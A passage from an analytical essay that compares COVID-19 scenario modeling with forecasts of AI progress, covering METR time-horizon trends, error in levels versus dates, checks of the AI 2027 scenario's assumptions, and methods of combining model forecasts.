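The doubling time holds up well against errors in the human times. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when few people tried a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty and tried several other variations, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

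The trend's slope is more reliable than its level because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

Doublings of an AI's time horizon may not all represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a constant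 underlying rate would seem to progress quickly until it reached 30-minute tasks, and then slow down.

Epoch AI's data show steady growth in computing power and a recent acceleration in capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, above the trend for reasoning models that preceded OpenAI's Astra.

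These figures allow a rough comparison with COVID-19. METR's confidence interval corresponds to 2.3 to 3.5 doublings per year, so s is about 0.3. On Redwood's figures, the rate rose by about 0.7 doublings per year between 2024 and 2025 and by less before that, so 0.5 is a rough value for a typical change over a year. For the epidemic, the comparison assumes that modelers know the current rate to within 0.15 doublings per week and that it typically changes by 0.2 in a week. Over four weeks, the typical change is then 0.4, which is enough to stop growth in an epidemic that was doubling every two and a half weeks.

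| Quantity | Forecast horizon | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 1 week | Factor of 1.1 |
| COVID-19 cases | 4 weeks | Factor of 2.1 |
| COVID-19 cases | 8 weeks | Factor of 7 |
| METR time horizon | 1 year | Factor of 1.3 |
| METR time horizon | 2 years | Factor of 2.0 |
| METR time horizon | 3 years | Factor of 3.4 |
| METR time horizon | 5 years | Factor of 12 |

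The epidemic inputs are illustrative, though the resulting error of a factor of about 2 at four weeks roughly matches the 50% errors of the American case models. The AI inputs come from data, but the drift figure is based on one or two observed changes in the growth rate. If drift is twice as large as assumed, the typical error at three years is a factor of about 9 instead of 3.4.

The table also omits uncertainty about the starting level, which is now large. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contain few very long tasks, and for many of those the human completion times are estimated rather than measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Metavert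 adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

### Errors in levels and errors in dates

Suppose one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every 4 months and another expects it to double every 7. After 12 months, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4. After 36 months, they differ by a factor of about 14, because the first forecaster expects nine doublings, or 512 times the starting level, and the second expects just over five, or 35 times.

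If the same forecasters are asked when the time horizon will have doubled eight times, one answers in 32 months and the other in 56. A difference of two years matters, but it sounds much less alarming than a factor of 14, even though both come from the same disagreement about the growth rate. An error in the level can be converted into an error in the date by multiplying the number of doublings it represents by the doubling time.

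At one doubling every 129 days, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress, even though METR had already tested that model.

Cotra's own forecast is an example of the conversion. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, within weeks of the forecast's publication. At a constant growth rate from 5 hours to 24, that level would have arrived in late July, more than five months later.

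Another advantage of forecasting dates is that forecasters can score them without choosing a scale for AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale one picks. Stretching the scale can make an error in the level of capability look larger or smaller, but it doesn't change the day on which an AI first passes a given test. Forecasters still have to choose a scale when they extrapolate a trend to predict that day.

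In epidemics too, a large error in the number of cases can correspond to a much smaller error in timing. With the early Michigan doubling times of 3 and 4 days, case forecasts differ elevenfold after six weeks, but twelve doublings take 36 days in one case and 48 in the other. An official who only needed to know when the hospitals would fill up could have used that forecast. But hospitals also had to know how many beds to prepare, which depends on the number of cases. And epidemics often peaked before reaching the forecast threshold, so the extrapolated date was for an event that never happened.

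AI forecasts have the same weakness. The time to reach a threshold is the number of doublings needed divided by the growth rate, so it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. A drop in the growth rate also moves the date more than an equal rise does. At 2.8 doublings per year, eight doublings take 34 months. Adding one doubling per year makes the date 9 months earlier, while subtracting one makes it 19 months later.

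How well AI performs in real work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from Epoch's index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If both kinds of time horizon double every 129 days, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so AI's performance in real work lags its performance on benchmarks by about 21 months.

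METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which gives some support to the idea of a fixed lag. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the lag will keep growing and dates forecast from benchmarks will be far too early. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, though, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no AI could reach 80%, however capable.

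### What would count as a turning point?

In an epidemic, the growth rate can fall below zero, and cases then decline almost as fast as they rose. Companies keep the AI models they have already built, so the capability of the best AI doesn't normally decline, and a turning point in AI is a slowdown or an acceleration.

The acceleration around 2024 is the clearest example so far, and *METR Time Horizons* links it to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from whether its attempts succeed. The post forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. While that share is small, a company can increase it tenfold by moving money from elsewhere, but once it is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Fast growth uses up the room to move money, much as an epidemic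 uses up susceptible people.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The post's argument could still prove right in 2027. It at least gives a cause that one can check, unlike a curve fitted to past time horizons.

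### Six curves through the same data

In June 2025, titotal drew six curves to show how little METR's data constrained forecasts. titotal gave each curve a plausible story, sometimes including a reason to ignore the earliest data, but endorsed none of the curves. The table shows when each curve reaches the two time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

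| Curve | Assumption | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The 2024–2025 growth rate continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
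| METR's trend | The 2019–2025 growth rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Data from 2026 have ruled out the two fastest curves. On both, the 80% time horizon would have reached about 250 hours by the middle of the year, but Metavert reports that the strongest models METR had measured were at 3 to 4 hours. Naam infers a much higher figure from Epoch's index, 26.7 hours for September 1, but even that is only about a tenth of what the curves required. Growth could still be superexponential if the acceleration is weaker or starts later than those curves assumed.

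METR's original trend and the quadexp curve predicted slower progress than has occurred. For April 2026, when the best models passed 3 hours, METR's trend gives a little under an hour. So does the quadexp curve, judging by the parameters and dates titotal published. The curves no longer fit the data, though their later dates could still prove right if progress slows.

The new normal curve has done best. Its figure of 3.3 hours for April was almost exactly right, but it gives only about 8 hours for September. If the inferred 26.7 hours is correct, growth has since been faster than this curve too.

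Ruling out the last gasp curve is harder. Suppose a logistic (S-shaped) curve starts with a doubling time of 3.5 months and levels off at 10 hours. It gives about 2.5 hours in April, which is too close to 3.3 for such noisy data to separate them. The September estimate would rule out a ceiling of 10 hours, but titotal chose that number arbitrarily, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours would fit just as well as no ceiling. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data.

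About a year of new data was therefore enough to reject four of the six curves. The remaining two, one showing continued fast growth and the other an eventual ceiling, differ more in the long run than most of the rejected curves did.

### Chips on order

One argument for trusting long-range AI forecasts is that companies plan data centers, electricity connections and chip purchases years ahead, so part of the computing power of 2028 is already on order or under construction. COVID-19 forecasters had no comparable information even four weeks ahead. If capability depends mainly on effective compute, as in the models of Davidson and the AI Futures Project, steady growth in computing power should keep capability growth fairly steady too.

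This is a good reason to expect AI forecasts to stay useful longer than epidemic ones, but it covers only part of the problem. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms, which nobody orders in advance. Even hardware can surprise forecasters. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power of Broadcom's AI chip shipments doubled in a single quarter. The choice of measure also matters. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, while the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much. A forecaster who predicted raw computing capacity perfectly could still have badly underestimated how many agents it could run.

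### What past data cannot show

The case against long-range forecasts is that the most important changes may not show up in the data until they happen. The variance formula assumes that growth drifts in many small steps. A hard limit on training data or electricity would cut growth in one large step, and strong AI R&D feedback would keep pushing growth up. Either would make the real error much larger than the formula suggests. The speedup that METR reported at Anthropic, which was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model, may be an early example of such a change.

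Extrapolating the recent trend has worked well over about a year, and the inputs are steady enough to make two years plausible. Forecasts of a later takeoff depend mostly on what the forecaster believes about feedback and limits. Direct evidence about these would help more than a longer record of time horizons.

It would help even less if the limit lies in work the trend doesn't measure. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Choosing a research direction is work of this kind, and an AI that automates research has to do it well.

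## Why did COVID-19 scenarios go out of date, and can AI scenarios be checked the same way?

Predicting an epidemic or AI progress far ahead requires guessing what will change. Scenario modelers state these guesses as assumptions, which can go out of date. New variants that the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had not allowed for made 7 of its 14 published rounds obsolete, after 22 weeks on average.

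Evaluators can check an AI scenario in much the same way, by first comparing its assumptions with what happened and then judging its predictions. In *AI 2027*, the assumptions about computing power have held up well so far, but the assumption about the leading company's advantage has not. How much AI speeds up AI research is the assumption that matters most for takeoff, and it is also the hardest to check.

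### How often the assumptions were right

The hub's organizers bracketed a factor when the real value fell between their two assumptions, for example when they assumed that 70% or 80% of people would get vaccinated and 75% did. The 14 published rounds had two factors each, or 28 in all. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of them against later data, and the organizers had bracketed the real value for 14. (The paper gives 9 rounds with at least one success, but its round-by-round results show 10.)

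All five failures were about vaccination. In Round 7, more people got vaccinated than either assumption allowed for, and in Round 16, fewer did. The assumptions about variants and fading immunity did better, but they were also harder to prove wrong. Officials counted vaccinations every week, whereas a variant's transmissibility has to be estimated, and published estimates differ. One study's estimate for Delta was above the hub's range.

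Three of the nine unchecked factors were about measures such as distancing. Howerton and colleagues had data on official rules and people's movements, but no good data on how well people complied. Another four involved hypothetical variants, and there were no data on how well the later variants evaded immunity. The other two were not meant to bracket anything.

### How long the scenarios lasted

Howerton and colleagues counted a variant as unanticipated if a round's scenarios had left it out. Once such a variant caused more than half of infections nationally, they treated all four of that round's scenarios as invalid from then on. Delta alone invalidated four rounds. Omicron arrived while the hub was preparing Round 10, and the organizers cancelled that round before releasing it.

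A few rounds that lasted much longer raised the average to 22 weeks, but the median was only 16. Officials had even less time to use the projections, because the hub took an average of five weeks to publish results after the scenarios were finished.

After the first Omicron wave, the organizers used one factor in each round to represent a possible new variant that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues treated these later scenarios as valid throughout, but they had no data for testing the assumptions about immune escape, so they could not have shown the scenarios to be wrong on that point. A vague assumption can seem valid for longer than a precise one because nobody can tell when it has failed.

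### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

Suppose a scenario assumes that half the population gets vaccinated, and a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions. Only 40% get vaccinated, and there are 10,500 admissions. The projection looks accurate because it is only 500 too low. But if half the population had been vaccinated, there would have been 8,000 admissions. The model's projection was 2,000 too high for that scenario, and the optimistic assumption about vaccination hid the mistake.

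Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, write this as a sum:

projection − outcome = model error + assumption error

−500 = (10,000 − 8,000) + (8,000 − 10,500)

They also suggest adding the two errors without their signs, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Here that gives a total error of 4,500. This total is hard to calculate in practice because nobody observes the 8,000.

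In the 2023 evaluation, Howerton and colleagues dealt with this problem by scoring only projections whose assumptions had turned out to be close to reality, which they called plausible scenario-weeks. They first dropped the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unanticipated variant took over. In each round they then kept the scenario that best matched later data on vaccination and variants, or two scenarios when they could not tell from the data which matched better. This left 31% of all scenario-weeks, in which any remaining error should come mainly from the models.

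If the selection had worked perfectly and the models had been well calibrated, the selected projections should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons (three outcomes in each of 14 rounds). Howerton and colleagues conclude that the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

Choosing the scenarios afterwards also gives scenario modelers an advantage over forecasters. Howerton and colleagues chose scenarios by their assumptions rather than their scores, but the hub still had four scenarios in each round, whereas a forecaster has one forecast. They also judged each scenario's plausibility for the country as a whole, although vaccination differed between states.

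Howerton and Lessler later tested this kind of selection in a simulation, where they knew what would have happened under every scenario. They simulated epidemics in 50 places, with projections for vaccination rates of 30% and 50% and real rates somewhere in between. Using the nearest scenario gave systematically biased estimates of the models' errors. Two other methods did better:

- Rerun each model with the real vaccination rate, then use the differences between places to estimate how its error depends on vaccination.
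- Use the differences between places to estimate what would have happened at 30% and at 50%, then compare the original projections with those estimates.

They recommend the second of these in most cases, and the nearest scenario only if neither is possible. Rerunning a model is open to bias, because modelers who already know the outcome have a reason to make their model look good.

### How the projections scored

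For the plausible scenario-weeks, Howerton and colleagues compared the hub's combined projections with a naive model that kept counts at their latest level for the whole period, and with the Forecast Hub's ensemble forecast made four weeks before each date. The table gives the ratio of weighted interval scores (WIS), so a value below 1 means the scenario projections were better.

| Outcome | Compared with the naive model | Compared with four-week forecasts |
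|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Overall, the projections were clearly better than assuming no change, but their relative accuracy varied greatly between rounds. For cases, the ratio of their error to the error from assuming no change was 0.14 in the best round and 3.33 in the worst.

The comparison with the four-week forecasts is less fair to the hub than it looks. For the 20th week of a projection, the forecasters were working in the 16th week, with months of data that the scenario modelers had not seen. Someone planning in January for May could not have used a forecast made in April. The comparison does show that forecasts made with fresh data usually performed better than months-old projections, even when the projections' assumptions were roughly correct.

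The hub was much worse at predicting when the trend would change. Howerton and colleagues labeled each week as increasing, flat or decreasing, based on the change over two weeks. The median projection got 43% of the labels right, the same as the four-week forecasts, while random guessing would have got 33%. But of the weeks that were increasing, the median projection labeled only 24% correctly. It showed a decrease in 23% and little change in the rest.

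One reason is that combining models can flatten the projected curve. If one model projects a wave in October and another projects it in December, the median may show hardly any wave. The 95th percentile caught 46% of the increases, but it gave more false alarms than the median.

*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) avoided picking a plausible scenario by taking the median across all four scenarios at each probability level and scoring the result as if it were an ordinary forecast. It still dropped the weeks after unanticipated variants.

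By this method, the median error for deaths across states and rounds was 6% to 13% below the no-change baseline, a far smaller improvement than the 58% in the table. The two studies cover different rounds and average the scores differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from choosing scenarios afterwards. Pooling also makes sense only when the scenarios are meant to surround the likely outcome, so it would be misleading for a round that included, say, a world without vaccines purely for comparison.

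### Delta, Omicron and Round 13

The hub's worst failure came when its stated assumptions were mostly right. In Round 6, the organizers assumed that Delta was either 20% or 60% more transmissible than Alpha, and in Round 7 either 40% or 60%. Most later estimates fell inside these ranges. Yet Bay and colleagues point out that cases, hospital admissions and deaths were higher than even the pessimistic scenarios projected.

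Howerton and colleagues give several likely reasons: vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in more than transmissibility, and people changed their behavior when cases were low in early summer. The organizers had covered a range of values for the factors they chose to vary, but the problems came from factors they had not varied. Whether that was a scenario error or a model error depends on who was responsible for the assumptions about those factors, and Bay and colleagues think it was some of both.

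The projections had still pointed to a resurgence. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) argue in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* that these projections helped people plan for Delta despite their poor scores.

The modelers did much better with the first Omicron wave. On December 22, 2021, they warned that cases would probably pass Delta's peak by the first week of January. They were far less sure about hospitalizations. Their preliminary projections ranged from about half of Delta's peak to twice the highest level of the pandemic so far, according to the statement reproduced with the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022).

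In Rounds 11 and 12, the hub's scenarios bracketed Omicron's transmissibility and severity. Its projections followed the wave closely for three months and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and hospital admissions. Howerton and colleagues are not sure why these rounds did so well, but they mention early data from South Africa, fairly stable behavior, and a variant that evaded immunity so well that differences in past immunity mattered less. The modelers also had to project only about 12 weeks ahead.

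Round 13 projected 52 weeks ahead from March 2022, and its accuracy fell quickly. Its scenarios differed in how long immunity lasted and whether a new variant arrived in May. They assumed a median duration of immunity of either 4 or 10 months, and later research gave estimates within that range. Under the most optimistic scenario, the hub's 95% interval for deaths over the year ran from 9,000 to 324,000.

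The models disagreed strongly even under the same scenario. The organizers had fixed the average duration of immunity and the lowest level it could fall to, but not how it declined to that level. Suppose immunity lasts a median of four months. If people lose it at a constant rate, about 29% have lost it after two months. If nearly everyone loses it around the fourth month, almost nobody has lost it by then. Both patterns fit the scenario, but they imply different numbers of susceptible people in any given month, and therefore different dates for the next wave.

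The modelers also had little data to fit their models to at the start, because case numbers were low. An assumption that looks precise can leave out a detail that the result depends on, and teams will then fill in that detail differently.

### Checking the assumptions of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* states more of its assumptions than most writing about the future does, so others can check many of them.

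Computing power is the easiest to check. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. The leading company's share would also rise, so that company's computing power would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

The world's stock grew faster than that in 2025, tripling by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leading company and estimated that it had the equivalent of 460,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.4 times would have given it about 1.6 million a year later, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the figure at 1.7 million. The largest training run may be an exception. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any leading company had done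 a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's from a year earlier, but companies disclose too little to be sure.

The effect of AI on research speed is much less clear. In the scenario, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but early evidence suggested a smaller speedup. In a METR trial using early-2025 tools, programmers took longer when allowed to use AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speedup of 2 times for coding, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this implied a much smaller speedup for research as a whole, because experiments also need computing power.

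The forecasters later inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In their original timelines model, a 1.9-fold speedup of software research makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast, so the 1.7 estimate would put reality ahead of the scenario, while the 1.3 that METR also considered plausible would put it behind. The AI Futures Project has said it wishes it had better estimates.

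The assumption about competition failed early. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead among top American companies to be zero to two months. A reader commented that it may not make sense to name a leader, since different companies are ahead in different areas.

The scenario also includes government action. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that this did not seem to have happened, though they noted that they are not experts on China. They thought the scenario's prediction that Chinese AI would be six months behind was about right, although one index puts the gap at four months.

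| Assumption in *AI 2027* | Evidence so far | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year | Tripled in 2025 | Real growth was faster |
| Leading company's computing power grows 3.4 times a year | OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025 | Roughly |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Behind in February 2026, possibly ahead by November | Unclear |
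| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | 0 to 2 months in February 2026 | No |
| China is about 6 months behind | About 4 months on one index | Roughly |
| China unites its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Apparently not |
| Leading company can protect itself from criminal hackers and insiders | Not secure against current AI agents in August 2026 | No |

These results suggest that the scenario's error for 2025 was mainly what the hub calls model error. AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario, although computing power grew about as fast as assumed. So the shortfall came mostly from the modelers expecting too much from that computing power.

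Assumptions and model are harder to separate in *AI 2027* than they were in the COVID-19 scenarios. The hub's organizers set the assumptions and separate teams built the models, whereas the same small group did both for *AI 2027*. That group could call the effect of AI on research speed either an assumption or a result of their model, and an error about it would count differently in each case. Howerton and Lessler recommend settling this kind of question when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can choose the more flattering answer later.

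The better methods for checking COVID-19 scenarios are hard to apply to AI. The AI Futures Project can rerun its newer model as if it were April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this would have predicted slower growth in METR time horizons than their published curve, and so would have been more accurate. But they built the newer model after seeing most of 2025. The methods also need many places with different conditions, and there is only one history of AI development to study. One might compare companies whose computing power grew at different rates, but companies copy each other's ideas and hire each other's staff, so they are a poor substitute for the 50 states.

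### A two-by-two design for AI

*AI 2027* gives a single value for each assumption, so it could not bracket any of them between a low and a high value. The hub's design would require two levels of each factor. The example below is only an illustration and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

One factor is how fast the leading company's computing power grows over the next two years. It either doubles each year or quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The other is the strength of AI R&D feedback. Suppose software efficiency would double every year without help from AI. With weak feedback, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast in both years, so efficiency doubles three times over the two years. With strong feedback, AI makes research twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second, so efficiency doubles six times.

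Computing power adds two or four more doublings. The table shows how much effective compute grows over the two years.

| | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles each year | 32 times | 256 times |
| Computing power quadruples each year | 128 times | 1,024 times |

With these numbers, slow growth in computing power with strong feedback leads to more progress than fast growth with weak feedback. Actual modeling teams would run their own models under all four scenarios, and their results would differ from this simple multiplication. For example, research needs computing power for experiments, so slower growth would probably weaken the feedback too.

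How to read the table depends on who is using it. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between factors that a decision maker can control and factors that are uncertain. Both factors in the table are uncertain for an investor, but the first is a decision for a government that could limit computing power. Runge and colleagues consider this mix of one decision and one uncertainty the most useful design for decision makers, because it shows whether the best choice depends on the uncertain factor.

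They also advise choosing factors that someone can eventually measure. Computing power qualifies, since outsiders can estimate it from chip sales and data centers. Scenarios about feedback could end up like the hub's distancing scenarios, with nothing to check them against. To avoid this, the organizers would have to agree in advance on how to measure feedback, for example by repeating the same study at the same companies every year.

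New data might also show which scenario is coming true. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues, 2026) looks back at two American flu seasons and repeatedly selects the model runs that fit the hospital data up to that point. This method could identify the most likely scenario early in each season.

The AI example would be harder to check. After one year, strong feedback has produced only half a doubling more than weak feedback, a factor of 1.4, which uncertainty about software efficiency could easily hide. The difference grows to a factor of 8 by the end of the second year, but the scenarios end then too. Selecting among existing runs also cannot reveal a future that no modeler included.

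### What would count as an unanticipated variant?

An unanticipated variant spread across the country and broke an assumption shared by all four of the hub's scenarios. A new training method could do the same to AI scenarios. METR time horizons began growing faster around 2024, possibly because of reinforcement learning, so a 2022 scenario that assumed the old growth rate would have gone out of date.

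AI researchers find new methods all the time, and past growth in software efficiency already includes their usual effect. If modelers could treat any new method like a new COVID-19 variant, they could excuse almost any missed projection. They would need to set a rule before the scenario starts, such as setting the scenario aside only if a new method cuts the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of ten within a few months.

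The hub moved toward this approach in Round 16, when the organizers replaced individual variants with groups of variants that evaded immunity to a similar degree. An AI scenario could likewise specify the size of a jump in efficiency without guessing which method would cause it.

It would still be hard to know when the jump had happened. Genetic sequencing showed when a COVID-19 variant was causing more than half of infections, and the figures were public. AI companies often keep their methods secret, so outsiders may notice only that new models are better than expected. Secrecy would also remove early warnings like the data from South Africa before Omicron spread in the United States.

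The hub's average of 22 weeks reflects how fast one virus evolved, so it can't be used to predict how often AI scenarios will go out of date. Non-technical events could also make them out of date. For example, the AI Futures Project's current dates all assume that nobody slows AI development down, and a law that limited computing power would break that assumption.

Such a law would at least be easy to date. Under the hub's rule, evaluators would drop every forecast for the period after it passed and never learn whether those forecasts would have been right. They could learn more by rerunning the model with the lower computing power, if its authors had published the code before the law passed.

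## When does combining models help?

Nobody could know in advance which COVID-19 model would do best, so both American hubs combined the models they received. Combining forecasts limits the harm from any one bad model and cancels some of the errors that the models don't share, but it can't remove errors that all of them make. That is a problem for modeling AI takeoff, because there are few models and many rely on the same data and similar assumptions.

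### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

There are two main ways to combine probability forecasts. Averaging quantiles means taking the same percentile from every model, such as the 10th, and averaging the values. The linear opinion pool instead takes one value, such as a date, and averages the probabilities that the models give for reaching it. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, define the two methods like this, here with equal weights:

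averaged quantiles: F⁻¹(p) = average of Fᵢ⁻¹(p) over all models

linear opinion pool: F(x) = average of Fᵢ(x) over all models

Fᵢ(x) is model i's probability that the outcome will be x or lower, and Fᵢ⁻¹(p) is the value at percentile p of its forecast.

Suppose one model expects some AI system in 2028 and another expects it in 2038, and each gives a 95% chance that its date is right to within a year. With bell-shaped distributions, the combined forecasts are:

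| | Averaged quantiles | Linear opinion pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 2033 | 2033 |
| 95% interval | 2032 to 2034 | 2027 to 2039 |
| Chance of arrival by 2030 | Almost 0 | 50% |
| Chance of arrival between 2032 and 2034 | 95% | Almost 0 |

If one model confidently predicts takeoff around 2028 and another around 2038, averaging their quantiles gives a confident forecast of 2033, a date that both models practically rule out. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both peaks. A government deciding whether to prepare for takeoff by 2030 would see almost no risk in the first forecast and even odds in the second.

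The two methods always give the same mean, but the pool is at least as wide. Its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example that is about 0.26 + 25, so nearly all of the pool's variance comes from disagreement between the models.

Publishing only the pool's median hides this disagreement again, because the median is also 2033. It is also very sensitive to the weights, moving to 2029 if the early model gets 51% of the weight and to 2037 if the late model does.

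Which method is better depends on why the models disagree. If they are noisy estimates of the same thing, their differences are errors, and it makes sense to average them out. If they rest on rival theories, the truth may lie near one of them and is almost certainly not in between.

Howerton and colleagues tested this with simulated epidemics among 1,000 people. They used four models with different transmission rates, two of which assumed that immunity fades. In the other two, nobody catches the disease twice, so the year's total can't exceed 1,000 cases. When immunity faded, the disease usually either died out after 500 to 1,000 cases or persisted and caused 1,500 to 2,000. Averaging the models' quantiles put the upper peak of the combined forecast between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where no model had a peak. The pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

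The result was different for the number of cases in the worst week, which comes before immunity has had time to fade. For this number, the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and averaging quantiles scored better on 54% of outcomes, or 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. In all these tests the truth lay within the range that the models covered, which may not be true in a real epidemic.

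If every model is already well calibrated, pooling models that differ makes the intervals too wide. Pooling works best when the individual models are overconfident, as most COVID-19 models were.

### What pooling did for the COVID-19 scenarios

The US Scenario Modeling Hub chose the pool because its organizers thought the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic. From the fourth round on, they used a trimmed version, which drops the highest and lowest probability at each value and averages the rest. The evaluation by Howerton and colleagues compares how often the 95% intervals contained the outcome:

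| Outcome | Trimmed pool | Median individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The trimmed pool was still overconfident, but far less so than a typical model. It ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons (93%) and came first in 19, more often than any individual model. Only four to nine teams took part in each round, so a random ranking would put the pool in the top three 60% of the time with four models and 30% of the time with nine. The pool's 93% is well above both rates, although the ranking covers only the weeks and scenarios whose assumptions had roughly held. The trimmed pool also beat both an untrimmed pool and the median of the models' quantiles.

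The method of combining models matters most for extreme outcomes. In July 2022, three models projected cases in Spain for the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of combining their results. Pooling the models' simulations gave similar central projections to taking the median of the models' quantiles, but the upper end of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people with pooling and only 173 with the median. Spain's later counts didn't match the simulations in which cases were high all winter, though one winter can't show that the higher bound was unreasonable.

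The European hub asked its teams for complete simulated epidemics instead of a separate distribution for each week. This let the researchers count the peaks in each simulation and add up its cases over the year, which they couldn't have done with weekly quantiles.

Takeoff speed raises the same issue. Suppose a model gives equal chances that an Automated Coder arrives in 2028 or 2030, and equal chances that superintelligence arrives in 2031 or 2033. The time between the two might be three years in every simulation, or one year in half of them and five years in the other half. Both cases produce the same forecasts for each date, so anyone pooling takeoff models would need the full simulations.

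### Learning weights from past scores

It seems wasteful to give a poor model as much weight as a good one. Ray and colleagues therefore tested "trained" ensembles for the US Forecast Hub, which favor models with good recent scores. The weights followed the formula

weight of a model ∝ exp(−θ × its relative WIS over the past 12 weeks)

Every model gets the same weight if θ is 0, while a θ of 5 gives a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 about 4.5 times the weight of a model at 1.0. Every week the team picked the θ that would have worked best over the recent past and included only the ten best models.

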